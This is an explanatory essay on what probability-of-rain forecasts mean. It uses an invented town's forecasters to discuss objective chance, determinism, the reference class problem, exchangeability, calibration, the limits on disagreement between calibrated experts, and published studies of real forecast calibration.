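Here C stands for the probabilities a reasonable person would assign before having any evidence. A is an event, such as rain tomorrow. X is the statement that the chance of A, at a particular time, equals *x*. E is any further evidence that is compatible with X and *admissible* at that time.

Evidence is admissible if it affects how strongly you expect an event only by affecting what you think its chance is. Suppose the coin's centre of mass is off-centre, and it has landed heads on 86 of its last 100 tosses. Normally this would convince you that the chance of heads is well above 50 percent. But if you remain certain that the chance on the next toss is 50 percent, Lewis thinks your personal probability should stay at 0.5 too. A reliable witness's report that the coin landed heads is inadmissible, because it bears directly on the outcome. You should believe it even if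 you are certain that the chance was 50 percent before the toss.

Lewis generally counted all facts about history up to the time in question as admissible, along with information about how chances depend on history. The barometer, the wind and the town's rain records are therefore admissible this evening, but a reading from tomorrow's rain gauge would not be. Lewis did not fully define admissibility, and Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, objects that the principle's content depends on what counts as admissible and that there is no agreement on this.

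People are usually unsure what the chance is. Lewis imagines someone who is 27 percent confident that a coin's chance of heads is 50 percent, 22 percent confident that it is 35 percent, and 51 percent confident that it is 80 percent. That person's probability of heads should be the weighted average:

0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62.

None of the chances this person thinks possible is 62 percent, but 62 percent is still the right degree of belief.

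The same thing can happen to the town's forecasters. If the frequencies in the table are also physical chances, the chance of rain on an evening with a low barometer and a west wind is 80 percent, which matches the two-instrument forecaster's number. The barometer forecaster's 50 percent is halfway between the two possible chances, 80 and 20, so it is reasonable even though the forecaster knows it isn't the chance. The same goes for the wind forecaster's 48 percent, which is halfway between 80 and 16.

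Someone who believes in physical chance can therefore say that when two forecasters give different probabilities for the same event, at most one matches the event's chance, though both may be reasonable. A forecast that matched the chance would be as close to true as a forecast can be.

This applies only to forecasts made at the same time, because chances change. Lewis describes someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42 percent at the start, fall to 26 percent by 11:30 after some bad turns, and rise to 78 percent by 11:45. Likewise, a 70 percent forecast on Monday and a 90 percent forecast on Tuesday for rain on Wednesday could each match the chance at the time.

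It is harder to say why chance should guide belief at all. Schwarz imagines God creating a world by turning a dial to fix a coin's chance of heads and then choosing separately how each toss will land. If these decisions are independent, it is hard to see why we should be able to infer the dial's setting from the tosses, or use the setting to predict them. Lewis had a similar worry about propensities. In 1994 he proposed that chances are the probabilities in whichever set of laws best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with everything that ever happens. This makes chances depend on the whole pattern of events, so it is less surprising that they should guide our expectations of those events.

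Others defend propensities. In *Rationalizing the Principal Principle for Non-Humean Chance*, Khawaja (2022) argues that over a long enough run, people who follow the principle have a chance close to 1 of forming true beliefs about frequencies. This follows from the mathematics, but it justifies the principle only if we should prefer methods with a high chance of success. Someone who doubts that chance should guide belief will also doubt that we should prefer such methods. Khawaja admits that the argument may look circular, but replies that Lewis's defenders need much the same assumption. Nobody has seen the whole pattern of events, so even on Lewis's account, we can only be likely to have judged the chances correctly.

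### Does tomorrow's rain have a chance other than 0 or 1?

The survey *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?* (2017) lists the weather, with coin flips and dice rolls, among the things that appear to be matters of chance, though that appearance may be misleading. A world is *deterministic* if its complete state at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Meteorologists' equations for how air moves are deterministic, since the same starting values always lead to the same weather. If the atmosphere works like this, the state of the world this evening already settles whether it will rain tomorrow. Lewis wrote that reconciling chance with determinism "can't be done." On his account, everything about this evening is admissible, so combining it with the laws would bring any reasonable person's probability of rain, and therefore the chance of rain, to 0 or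 1.

A deterministic process can look random because small differences grow. Suppose we start with a number between 0 and 1, double it each day, and drop anything in front of the decimal point, and that it rains whenever the result is 0.7 or more. The rule is deterministic, but for almost every starting number it rains on 30 percent of days in the long run. If two starting numbers differ by a billionth, the difference doubles each day, and after about 30 days the weather from one is no guide to the weather from the other. A forecaster who knows the starting number to three decimal places can do well for about a week, but a few days later can do no better than forecast a 30 percent chance of rain every day.

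The atmosphere is far more complicated, but small differences grow there too. Forecast centres allow for this by running a computer model several times, each from a slightly different estimate of the current conditions. In the simplest version, if 7 runs out of 10 produce rain, the forecast is 70 percent. That 70 percent reflects the forecasters' uncertainty about the current conditions, and better measurements would change it.

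Quantum physics may leave some room for real chance. On the usual understanding, nothing about a radium atom settles when it will decay. Lewis thought even coin tosses were chancy, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance between the coin and the air. Rain seems at least as exposed to such events, but they may not have time to affect the weather by tomorrow. Under the doubling rule, a difference in the thirtieth decimal place takes about 100 days to affect the weather. If quantum events affect the atmosphere similarly, they could change next month's rain while barely affecting tomorrow's. The chance of rain tomorrow would then be strictly between 0 and 1, but it might be 0.9999 or 0.0001, far from the 70 or 90 percent our forecasters announced.

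Some philosophers reject the assumption that determinism rules out chances between 0 and 1. Luke Glynn complains that Popper and Lewis asserted this assumption with little argument, although classical statistical mechanics, the physics of heat and gases, has deterministic laws and yields such probabilities. In *Chance and Determinism*, Emery explains the case for taking these probabilities to be chances. Suppose a gas fills one half of a box and someone removes the partition. Nearly all arrangements of the molecules lead the gas to spread out, though a few would keep it where it is. In a theory that goes back to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, the probability of a set of arrangements is proportional to its size, measured in a standard way, so the gas is overwhelmingly likely to spread.

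Emery argues that these probabilities must belong to the world because they explain why gases spread, and a gas doesn't spread because of what anyone believes about it. Showing that they tell us what to expect wouldn't be enough, since a reasonable person's degrees of belief could do that too. Opponents answer that the exact positions and speeds of the molecules already explain what happens in any particular box. Emery replies that physicists routinely give the probabilistic explanation and that we should accept it unless we find a good reason not to. In *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, Briggs adds that such chances also seem to be common in casinos and evolutionary theory, and rejects the attempt to explain them away as quantum indeterminism carrying over to larger things.

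This could give rain a chance of 80 percent even in a deterministic world. We would describe this evening's weather and ask what share of the detailed arrangements of air that fit the description lead to rain. That share depends on the description. In the invented town, it would presumably be about 50 percent for "low barometer" and 80 percent for "low barometer and west wind". Each figure could be a fact about the world, but we would still have to say which is *the* chance of rain.

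### Is 1,234,567,897 a prime number?

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Someone who doesn't know whether 1,234,567,897 is prime can still give a useful probability that it is, even though the answer doesn't depend on physical randomness.

Of the 9 billion ten-digit numbers, 404,204,977 are prime, or about 4.5 percent. Anyone can see that our number isn't divisible by 2 or 5, because it ends in 7, or by 3, because its digits add up to 52. Among the 2.4 billion ten-digit numbers that pass these tests, 16.8 percent are prime. Dividing by 7, 11 and 13 takes a little longer.

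| Smaller primes that don't divide the number | Share of such ten-digit numbers that are prime |
|---|---|
| None tested | 4.5% |
| 2, 3, 5 | 16.8% |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 19.6% |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 21.6% |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | 23.4% |

Someone else might know that primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and that about 1 in ln *n* numbers near *n* is prime. Since 1,234,567,897 is near the low end of the ten-digit numbers, that person would start at 4.8 percent instead of 4.5, and say 17.9 percent after ruling out 2, 3 and 5 as factors.

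The next test shows that the number is not prime, because 1,234,567,897 = 17 × 73 × 994,817. It never was prime, so every earlier test moved the probability further from the truth. Each figure was still sensible for someone who had done only those tests. It would be strange to accept 16.8 percent here without a physical chance but demand one before accepting a 70 percent forecast of rain. It makes no difference that tomorrow's rain is in the future, because we can also give a probability to rain in the town on some day in 2003, which is as settled as the arithmetic.

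The example is also awkward for the personal view. The rules of probability give every mathematical truth a probability of 1 and every mathematical falsehood a probability of 0, so a person who gives 16.8 percent to a false statement of arithmetic is, strictly speaking, incoherent. A bettor who did the division could sell that person a ticket that was certain to lose. Ramsey's and de Finetti's rules assume a person who never needs to work anything out, so they have to be loosened somewhat to apply to people who do.

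### Which cases should we count?

The forecasts of 16.8 and 17.9 percent differ because they come from comparing the number with different sets of numbers, just as the town's forecasters count different sets of days. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such sets the *reference class problem*.

Dawid explores this using the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. Sam's life insurer could find people who match him in age, sex, smoking, fruit and alcohol intake, and physical activity, and use their death rate as his risk. That figure would be very useful, but a different list of features would give a different one, and any list leaves out things that the insurer, or Sam, knows about him.

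As the insurer matched more and more features, the death rate might settle at a value that further detail wouldn't change. Dawid calls this value the "deep" risk, meaning Sam's risk given everything there is to know about him. He sees little evidence that such rates do settle down, though a believer in chance might hope to find physical chances this way. Evidence would also be hard to collect, because the group of people who match Sam keeps shrinking until only he is left, and a group of one has a death rate of 0 or 1. The town's observer would soon have the same trouble. The table has 250 days with a low barometer and a west wind. If the observer also noted eight yes-or-no facts about each evening, such as whether it was cloudy, those days would be divided among 256 groups, with less than one day per group on average.

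Even a coin toss might be predictable given enough detail about the molecules in the thumb, the coin and the air. Dawid has some sympathy for the reply that nobody meant information that deep, and that the probability of heads may stabilise with less detail. But he finds this vague, and he doesn't think a stable probability for coins would give us any reason to expect one for Sam.

More data doesn't remove the difficulty. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from how often he fails his other exams, or from how often other students fail statistics. Suppose the first figure is 10 percent and the second is 40 percent. Both could rest on thousands of results, and each seems to be a fair measure of Karl's risk. But neither reflects both his ability and how hard the exam is, and Dawid notes that it is far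 from obvious how to combine them.

Höltgen (2024) suggests in *Practical foundations for probability* that this need not be a problem. Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which is a way of describing a situation and a rule for turning the description into a number. This applies even to dice and observed frequencies. Different methods will therefore give different numbers. This seems right as an account of how people produce forecasts, but accepting it means giving up on finding the one number that would show which forecaster had matched the chance.

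### Opinions that behave as if there were a chance

De Finetti explained why people talk about unknown chances without assuming that there are any. Take the newcomer Ana, who began as though she had already seen one wet day and one dry one after a low barometer and a west wind. At the start, her probability that the next three such days will be wet, wet and dry, in that order, is

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

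Her probability of wet, dry and wet is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/12, and dry, wet and wet gives the same answer. Only the number of wet days affects her probability, not their order. Opinions with this property are *exchangeable*.

De Finetti proved that if your opinions about a series are exchangeable, however long the series may become, they must have a particular form. Your probability of any sequence with *h* wet days and *d* dry days is

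P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵈ μ(θ) dθ.

The same formula describes someone who believes that rain has a fixed chance θ on each of these days, independently of the others, but doesn't know θ. The function μ describes how that person's confidence is spread over the possible values of θ. Ana considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, so her μ is flat and the formula gives ∫₀¹ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, as before. Ben started out expecting less rain, and his μ is concentrated around 0.3.

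To see why the theorem holds, suppose you learn that 80 percent of the days in a very long series are wet, but not which ones. If your opinions are exchangeable, you consider every arrangement of the wet and dry days equally likely. Watching the first few days is like drawing balls from a huge urn in which 80 percent are white. Taking out a few balls hardly changes the mixture, so each draw has a probability of about 0.8 of being white, whatever came before. Since you don't know the percentage of wet days, your opinion is an average of the opinions you would hold under each percentage you think possible.

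Ana must therefore be certain that the frequency of rain on these days would settle at a fixed value if the series went on forever. If she learned that this value is 0.8, she would give each day a 0.8 probability of rain. This is very close to what Lewis's principle requires, but Ana doesn't need to believe in physical chance to reach it.

Exchangeability also requires less similarity between events than von Mises's series of similar events might suggest. Dawid points out that you can treat the exam results of a class as exchangeable even if you know that some students are much abler than others, provided you can't tell which. If you then learn that Karl is particularly bright, the failure rate of the class is no longer your probability that he will fail. Similarly, the barometer forecaster can treat all days after a low barometer reading alike until they learn about the wind.

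The mathematician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms concluded that "nothing is lost" if we do without objective chance. Schwarz considers this an exaggeration. Physicists say that a radium-227 atom has a 50 percent chance of decaying within 42 seconds. A strict follower of de Finetti has opinions about when particular atoms will decay, but can't say that this statement about chance is true. If chances merely reflect people's opinions, two scientists who start with different enough opinions could study the same data and report half-lives of 42 seconds and 42 years, and neither would be objectively wrong.

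Schwarz also doubts that rational opinions are exchangeable. It seems reasonable to expect heads after 16 tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads, but not after 16 tosses with eight heads in no obvious order. Someone with exchangeable opinions has to give heads the same probability in both cases. Weather creates a similar problem, because wet days tend to come in spells, so five wet days followed by five dry ones are more likely than strict alternation. Mathematicians have extended the theorem to opinions with weaker kinds of symmetry, but Schwarz isn't sure that an ideally rational person's opinions would have even those.

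Schwarz, however, defends a milder version of de Finetti's idea rather than going back to physical chance. In this version, people really do have beliefs about chance, and some starting opinions are irrational, so the scientist who reports 42 years has made a mistake. Schwarz also suggests why we think in terms of chances. Fifty coin tosses can turn out in more than a quadrillion ways, and nobody could remember a separate probability for each. An opinion about one unknown chance takes far less memory. Ana needs to keep only two numbers, her counts of wet and dry days. This is a conjecture about the brain, and Schwarz offers no experimental evidence for it.

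His objection about radium is strong, because physicists treat its half-life as a fact that everyone should accept. It matters less for rain, because the chance of rain tomorrow is not an accepted physical constant.

### Chance as the best-informed opinion

Bradley takes a position between de Finetti's and Popper's. He defines the chance of an event at a given time as the degree of belief that everything knowable at that time would justify. It is the opinion of an imaginary reasoner who makes no mistakes and knows every fact that anyone could find out by some physically possible method. The reasoner knows the past and the present but not tomorrow's outcome. Bradley also assumes that the reasoner doesn't know the laws of nature, because they also cover the future. Someone who knew the laws and the complete state of a deterministic world could work out everything that would happen, so without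 this assumption every chance in such a world would again be 0 or 1.

This definition explains why chance should guide belief, because the imaginary reasoner knows everything you know and more, and draws the right conclusions from it. The definition also gives the forecasters who say 90 and 80 percent something to disagree about, since at most one of them agrees with the reasoner. The backward probability of a low barometer given rain is no longer a problem, because people can reason from effects to causes. 1,234,567,897 has no chance of being prime, because anyone can find out that it isn't.

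Bradley doesn't say which rules of reasoning, beyond coherence, the definition's imaginary reasoner follows. If de Finetti is right that coherent people with the same information may hold different opinions, several faultless reasoners may assign different probabilities. Bradley accepts that the evidence may not determine an exact probability, and says that in such cases the event has no precise chance. By Emery's definition, Bradley's chances aren't chances at all, because they depend on evidence and reasoning. They could give us reason to expect a gas to spread but could not explain why it does.

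Bradley also allows different sciences to put different limits on what the reasoner knows, and these limits matter a great deal for rain. A reasoner who has only the town's records and two instruments will say 80 percent after a low barometer and a west wind. A reasoner who knows the temperature and moisture of every cubic metre of air for hundreds of miles, and has learned from past data how air behaves, will probably say a number much closer to 0 or 100. Forecasters who say 80 and 90 percent might both be far from the second reasoner's number, and the next day they would learn only whether it had rained.

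## How can forecasters who give different numbers all be well calibrated?

One wet or dry day can't show whether 80 or 90 percent was the better forecast. With a long record, anyone can test a forecaster by comparing the forecasts with how often it rained, without first deciding whether rain has a physical chance. Forecasters who give different numbers for the same days can all pass this test.

### Sorting the days by forecast

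To check a forecaster's calibration, we sort past days by the forecast, so that all the 30 percent days are in one group and all the 70 percent days in another. Then we count the wet days in each group. Suppose the forecaster gave the probability *x* on *n*(*x*) days, and it rained on *r*(*x*) of them. The forecaster is *well calibrated* if

*r*(*x*)/*n*(*x*) = *x* for every probability *x* that the forecaster used.

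DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, define calibration in this way and explain that people can take such a forecaster's numbers at face value. They allow the frequency on the left to be a count from a finite record, a limit in an endless series, or the personal probability of someone comparing forecasters. Followers of de Finetti and of von Mises can therefore use the idea equally easily.

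In a real record, the frequency of rain seldom matches the stated probability exactly. If a forecaster has said 30 percent on only seven days, the two can't match, because 30 percent of seven is not a whole number. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid therefore groups all forecasts close to a given value and asks what happens as the record grows. A forecaster's *calibration curve* plots the frequency of rain against the stated probability. For a well-calibrated forecaster, it is the diagonal line on which the two are equal.

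It isn't enough to be right on average. Imagine a newcomer to the invented town who mistakes low barometer readings for high ones, and so says 10 percent on the 500 days when the barometer is low and 50 percent on the 500 days when it is high. These forecasts average 30 percent, and it rains on 30 percent of days. But it rains on half of the 10 percent days and on only a tenth of the 50 percent days. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, measure such errors with a *calibration score*, the average squared gap between forecast and frequency over all *N* days:

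K = Σ (*n*(*x*)/*N*) × (*r*(*x*)/*n*(*x*) − *x*)².

The sum covers every probability *x* the forecaster used. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0. The newcomer is off by 0.4 every day and scores 0.4², or 0.16.

Days are grouped by the probability the forecaster gave, so they don't have to resemble each other, and nobody has to decide which days are "like tomorrow". Dawid sees this as an advantage over defining probability as a frequency, which requires repeated trials under constant conditions.

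### The four forecasters' records

Each of the town's four forecasters gives the frequency of rain among the days that look the same to them. For example, it rained on 240 of the 500 days that followed a west wind (200 with a low barometer and 40 with a high one), so the wind forecaster says 48 percent.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days with this forecast | Wet days among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatological | 30% | 1,000 | 300 |
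| Barometer | 50% | 500 | 250 |
| Barometer | 10% | 500 | 50 |
| Wind | 48% | 500 | 240 |
| Wind | 12% | 500 | 60 |
| Two-instrument | 80% | 250 | 200 |
| Two-instrument | 20% | 250 | 50 |
| Two-instrument | 16% | 250 | 40 |
| Two-instrument | 4% | 250 | 10 |

In every row, the share of days that were wet equals the forecast, so all four forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The forecasts match the table because the forecasters took their numbers from it, but in this town the forecasts will also match the next 1,000 days.

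On an evening with a low barometer and a west wind, the four forecasters give 30, 50, 48 and 80 percent as the chance of rain at the same gauge the next day. Their records don't conflict because each forecaster counts that day in a different group. If it rains, the climatological forecaster adds a wet day to a group in which 30 percent of days are wet, and the two-instrument forecaster adds one to a group in which 80 percent are.

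It rained on 200 of the 250 days that followed a low barometer and a west wind, so someone who looked only at those days would think the climatological forecaster's 30 percent much too low. The same person would think it much too high for the 250 days that followed a high barometer and an east wind, when it rained only 10 times. These errors cancel out over the whole record. Ordinary calibration allows this because it compares forecasts with frequencies only within groups of days that the forecaster gave the same number. Stricter kinds of calibration also make the comparison within other groups.

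### Less information gives an average

The barometer forecaster's 50 and 10 percent and the wind forecaster's 48 and 12 percent are each the average of two of the two-instrument forecaster's numbers. The climatological forecaster's 30 percent is the average of all four.

This happens whenever one forecaster knows everything that another knows and something more. Suppose the less informed forecaster can't tell apart the days in a group of *n* days, of which *w* are wet. The better informed forecaster divides them into *k* smaller groups, with *n*₁, *n*₂, … , *n*ₖ days and *w*₁, *w*₂, … , *w*ₖ wet days. Every day belongs to exactly one of the smaller groups, so their days add up to *n* and their wet days to *w*. Therefore

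*w*/*n* = (*n*₁/*n*)(*w*₁/*n*₁) + (*n*₂/*n*)(*w*₂/*n*₂) + … + (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*w*ₖ/*n*ₖ).

On the left is the less informed forecaster's number. On the right is the average of the better informed forecaster's numbers, with each one weighted by its share of the days. For a low barometer, in the language of conditional probability,

P(rain | low) = P(west | low) × P(rain | low and west) + P(east | low) × P(rain | low and east)
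= 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

By the same arithmetic, anyone who uses an information base correctly will be calibrated. An information base divides the days into groups that the forecaster can tell apart, and the forecaster announces the frequency of rain in each. If several groups have the same frequency *x*, the forecaster says *x* on all of their days. The frequency of rain over those days is an average of numbers that all equal *x*, so it is also *x*.

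This proof works for any information, even useless information. Someone in the town who knew only the phase of the moon would presumably find that it rained on 30 percent of days in every phase. That person would give the same forecasts as the climatological forecaster and be just as well calibrated.

The two forecasters from the beginning, who said 70 and 90 percent about the same day, can both be well calibrated. Suppose one said 70 percent on each of 100 days, and it rained on 70 of them. The other, who knew more, said 90 percent on 50 of those days and 50 percent on the other 50. It rained on 45 of the 90 percent days and 25 of the 50 percent days, which makes 70 in total. Both forecasters' percentages match how often it rained, so neither has to change a number to account for the other's success.

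DeGroot and Fienberg write the averaging property as E(X | Y) = Y, where X is the better informed forecaster's probability, Y is the less informed forecaster's, and E stands for an average. For example, on the days when Y is 50 percent, X averages 50 percent.

Two forecasters can both be calibrated even when neither one's number is an average of the other's. This is true of the barometer forecaster and the wind forecaster, because each knows something that the other doesn't. On the 500 days when the barometer forecaster says 50 percent, the wind forecaster says 48 percent half the time and 12 percent half the time, for an average of 30 percent. Both are still calibrated over the whole record.

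Using information correctly includes knowing the frequencies, and a forecaster who is still learning them may be badly calibrated at first. The newcomer Ben, for example, started with too low a number and was slow to raise it. Ana's method gives a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* wet days out of *n*. Dawid uses this formula as an example and points out that if the frequency of rain settles at some value, the forecasts settle at the same value and so become calibrated. He also observes that this is a weak test of the method. Ana would pass it even if rain were much more likely after a wet day than after a dry one, a difference her formula ignores.

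### When wet and dry days alternate

Calibrated forecasters can differ widely and permanently. In a well-known example that Foster and Hart discuss, it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. One forecaster who has noticed the pattern gives a 100 percent chance of rain on odd days and 0 percent on even days. Another, who has noticed only that it rains on half of all days, gives 50 percent every day.

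| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain | Dry |
| Forecaster who knows the pattern | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forecaster who knows only the frequency | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both forecasters are calibrated. It rains on all of the days given a 100 percent chance, none of the days given 0 percent and half of the days given 50 percent. After an odd number of days there has been one more wet day than dry, so the constant forecaster is slightly off, but the error soon becomes negligible. After 101 days, for example, it has rained on 50.5 percent of them.

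A third person might know the pattern but be reluctant to sound certain, and so say 75 percent before odd days and 25 percent before even ones. It rains on every 75 percent day and on no 25 percent day, so this forecaster's calibration score is 0.25², or 1/16. Someone who knows which days will be wet can therefore be worse calibrated than someone who can't tell wet days from dry ones.

A forecaster in the invented town who knew every outcome in advance would say 100 percent before the 300 wet days and 0 percent before the 700 dry ones. This forecaster and the other four would all be calibrated, although the one with perfect foresight would be the most useful.

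### How far apart can they be?

In the town, the barometer and wind forecasters are 2 percentage points apart on half of the evenings, when a low barometer comes with a west wind or a high barometer with an east wind. On the other half they are 38 points apart. When wet and dry days alternate, the two forecasters are 50 points apart every day. The gap can be larger than 50 points on some days, but not on every day.

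Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, work out exactly how often they can occur. They imagine two experts who share a worldview, meaning that both start with the same probabilities for everything and would reach the same conclusion if they had the same evidence. The experts then receive different evidence and give probabilities X and Y for the same event. Burdzy and Pal ask how likely it is, by the probabilities the experts started with, that X and Y will differ by at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number. They write λ(δ) for the highest value this likelihood can approach, whatever the event and whatever evidence the experts might receive. For δ between 0 and 1/2,

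λ(δ) = 2δ/(1 + δ).

For a gap of at least 90 points, δ is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. Before seeing any evidence, two such experts should therefore think there is at most about an 18 percent chance that they will end up that far apart.

| Gap between the two forecasts | Highest possible probability of such a gap |
|---|---|
| At least 50 points | 100% |
| At least 60 points | 57% |
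| At least 80 points | 33% |
| At least 90 points | 18% |
| At least 99 points | 2% |

A gap of exactly 50 points can happen every time, as it does with alternating weather, but even a slightly larger one can happen at most about two-thirds of the time.

Burdzy and Pal also describe a case that reaches the limit. In a version of it about rain, a valley lies between the sea and some hills. Over 1,100 days, storms arrive from the sea on 100 days and from the hills on another 100, and the remaining 900 days are dry. A coast forecaster foresees every sea storm but no hill storms, and so says 100 percent before each sea storm and 10 percent on the other 1,000 days, 100 of which are wet. A hill forecaster foresees only the hill storms, and says 100 percent before each of those and 10 percent on all other days. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on each of the 200 wet days, about 18 percent of the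 total, one says 100 percent and the other says 10.

A short proof by the mathematician Jim Pitman, reproduced by Burdzy and Pal, shows why there must be a limit. The proof gives a slightly higher limit of 2δ, or 20 percent for a gap of 90 points. A forecast is *low* if it is 10 percent or less and *high* if it is 90 percent or more. When two calibrated forecasters are at least 90 points apart, one forecast must be low and the other high. The two can again be a coast forecaster and a hill forecaster, this time with any information at all.

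1. Take the days when the coast forecaster's number is low and the hill forecaster's is high. The wet ones are wet days on which the coast forecaster's number was low, and calibration limits these to 10 percent of the coast forecaster's low days. The dry ones are dry days on which the hill forecaster's number was high, and calibration limits these to 10 percent of the hill forecaster's high days.
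2. For the same reasons, the days when the hill forecaster's number is low and the coast forecaster's is high can't exceed 10 percent of the hill forecaster's low days plus 10 percent of the coast forecaster's high days.
3. Adding these together, the days with a gap of at least 90 points can't exceed 10 percent of each forecaster's low and high days combined. Neither forecaster can have more low and high days than there are days in the record, so the total is at most 10 percent plus 10 percent, or 20 percent of all days.

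Burdzy and Pal needed a much longer proof to bring the limit down from 20 percent to 18.

Pitman's argument assumes only that both forecasters are well calibrated, so it also applies to the records of people who don't share a worldview. If two forecasters are 90 points apart on a third of all days, at least one of them is badly calibrated. The same is true in Yudkowsky's lottery example if one person gives every ticket a 90 percent chance of winning and the other gives it almost none. But the limit doesn't rule out a gap of 20 points, such as 70 versus 90 percent, on every day of the record.

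Forecasters can be well calibrated without raising and lowering their numbers together. In the valley, whenever the coast forecaster goes up to 100 percent, the hill forecaster stays at 10 percent. Burdzy and Pal point out that the correlation between two calibrated experts' probabilities can take any value above −1, so their forecasts may tend to move in opposite directions.

### Are real weather forecasters calibrated?

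Many real forecasters are well calibrated even though they have no table of exact frequencies. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American forecasts of rain and of daily high and low temperatures, some from routine work and some from experiments. They concluded that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities, where "reliable" is the meteorologists' term for well calibrated. Dawid took their results to show that experienced forecasters are generally well calibrated, but noted that other researchers had found poor calibration elsewhere.

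In a far larger check, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) collected almost 13 million rain probabilities from three American providers for 734 weather stations over two years, including 1.4 million from the National Weather Service. The agency's numbers were somewhat too low. From October to March, its forecasts for the next day averaged 20.1 percent, but it rained 21.8 percent of the time. From April to September, its forecasts for three days ahead averaged 15.8 percent, but it rained 21.9 percent of the time. Part of the shortfall may be because the agency's website did not show 0 percent and seldom showed 10 percent, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0.

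They also tested each stated probability separately. If the true frequency of rain on *N* days is *f*, and the days are independent, the observed frequency should be within

*f* ± 2.58 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*N*)

If a forecaster is well calibrated, the observed frequency of rain should fall within a certain range around the forecast probability 99 percent of the time. Most of the National Weather Service's probabilities fell outside this range. That sounds worse than it is, because the test is very strict with so much data. For a 30 percent forecast, the margin is about 12 points with 100 days but only 1.2 points with 10,000. With 10,000 days, rain on 32 percent of them would fail the test, though few people planning a picnic would notice the difference. The days are also not independent, since one storm can wet many stations, and Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for this would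 widen the margin.

Forecasts for several days ahead are less informative than forecasts for tomorrow, but they don't have to be worse calibrated. Bickel and colleagues found that, among forecasts good enough to be useful, calibration hardly depended on how many days ahead they were made. As we would expect from the averaging property, forecasters with less information gave less extreme numbers. The standard deviation of the National Weather Service's October-to-March forecasts, a measure of their spread, fell from about 30 points one day ahead to about 23 points three days ahead.

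The Weather Channel, an American cable television network, did worse in an earlier study. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts from its website with the weather in 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. For the same day and the next few days, forecasts between 40 and 90 percent were well calibrated. Low forecasts greatly overstated the chance of rain. It rained after only 5.5 percent of the 4,930 same-day forecasts of 20 percent, or about 270 times instead of the expected 986.

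Bickel and Kim suspected the company's software. Its meteorologists edited a description of the weather, such as changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than setting the probabilities directly. A program then made the smallest change to the probabilities that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29 percent counted as a dry forecast, so the program seems to have treated 5 percent and 20 percent as nearly the same.

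Forecasts for more than a week ahead, which came from computers with little human editing, had a different fault. The company gave a 60 percent chance of rain in nearly a quarter of its eight-day forecasts, but almost never gave a 50 percent chance. For nine-day forecasts, it rained between 12 and 32 percent of the time whatever chance the company gave, so forecasts of 0 and 60 percent were too extreme.

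The overstatement later shrank, at least on average. In the earlier study, the company's next-day forecasts from April to September gave an average 26.2 percent chance of rain, and it rained on 19.8 percent of days. In the larger study a few years later, the average forecast was 22.5 percent, and it rained on 21.8 percent of days. The two studies covered different places, so changes in the company's forecasting may not explain all of the improvement.

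Running computer models from slightly different starting conditions can also give miscalibrated probabilities. If the runs are too similar, nearly all may produce rain when the outcome is still quite uncertain. According to *Consideration of Probability*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), low probabilities are often too low and high ones too high. Forecasters can use statistical corrections to bring them closer to the observed frequencies. The runs can also differ too much. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that the centre's November 2024 upgrade reduced excessive variation between runs in regions where storms usually travel, which improved calibration there.

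Listeners can correct for a poorly calibrated forecaster. Dawid mentions the common suggestion that if it rains on 20 percent of the days when a forecaster says 30 percent, listeners should treat that forecaster's 30 percent as 20 percent. By the same reasoning, someone who had followed The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts in 2005 could have read its 20 percent as about 5 percent. The correction works only while the forecaster's habits stay the same.

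Recent Australian rainfall forecasts were close to well calibrated. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Forecast accuracy* describes forecasts that give a range for the next day's rainfall, such as 2 to 6 millimetres. Rainfall should have a 75 percent chance of exceeding the lower figure, if that figure is above zero, and a 25 percent chance of exceeding the higher one. In 2025–26, it exceeded the lower figure 79 percent of the time and the higher figure 20 percent of the time.

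## If the climatological average is calibrated, why prefer a weather forecast?

In the invented town, the climatological forecaster says 30 percent every evening and is as well calibrated as the forecasters who read instruments. Calibration therefore can't explain why anyone would prefer the forecasts based on instruments. To explain that preference, we need to distinguish a forecast's validity from its skill.

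Forecasts are *valid relative to an information base* if they are based only on that information and are calibrated on every set of days it can pick out. The climatological forecaster can't tell one day from another, so the only set to check is the whole record, where the forecast of 30 percent matches the frequency of rain. The barometer forecaster can separate the days after low readings from the days after high ones, and the forecasts of 50 and 10 percent match the frequency of rain in each set. Someone who reads the barometer but still says 30 percent every evening is calibrated, because it rains on 30 percent of all days. But those forecasts aren't valid relative to what the person knows, because it rains on half of the days after a low reading.

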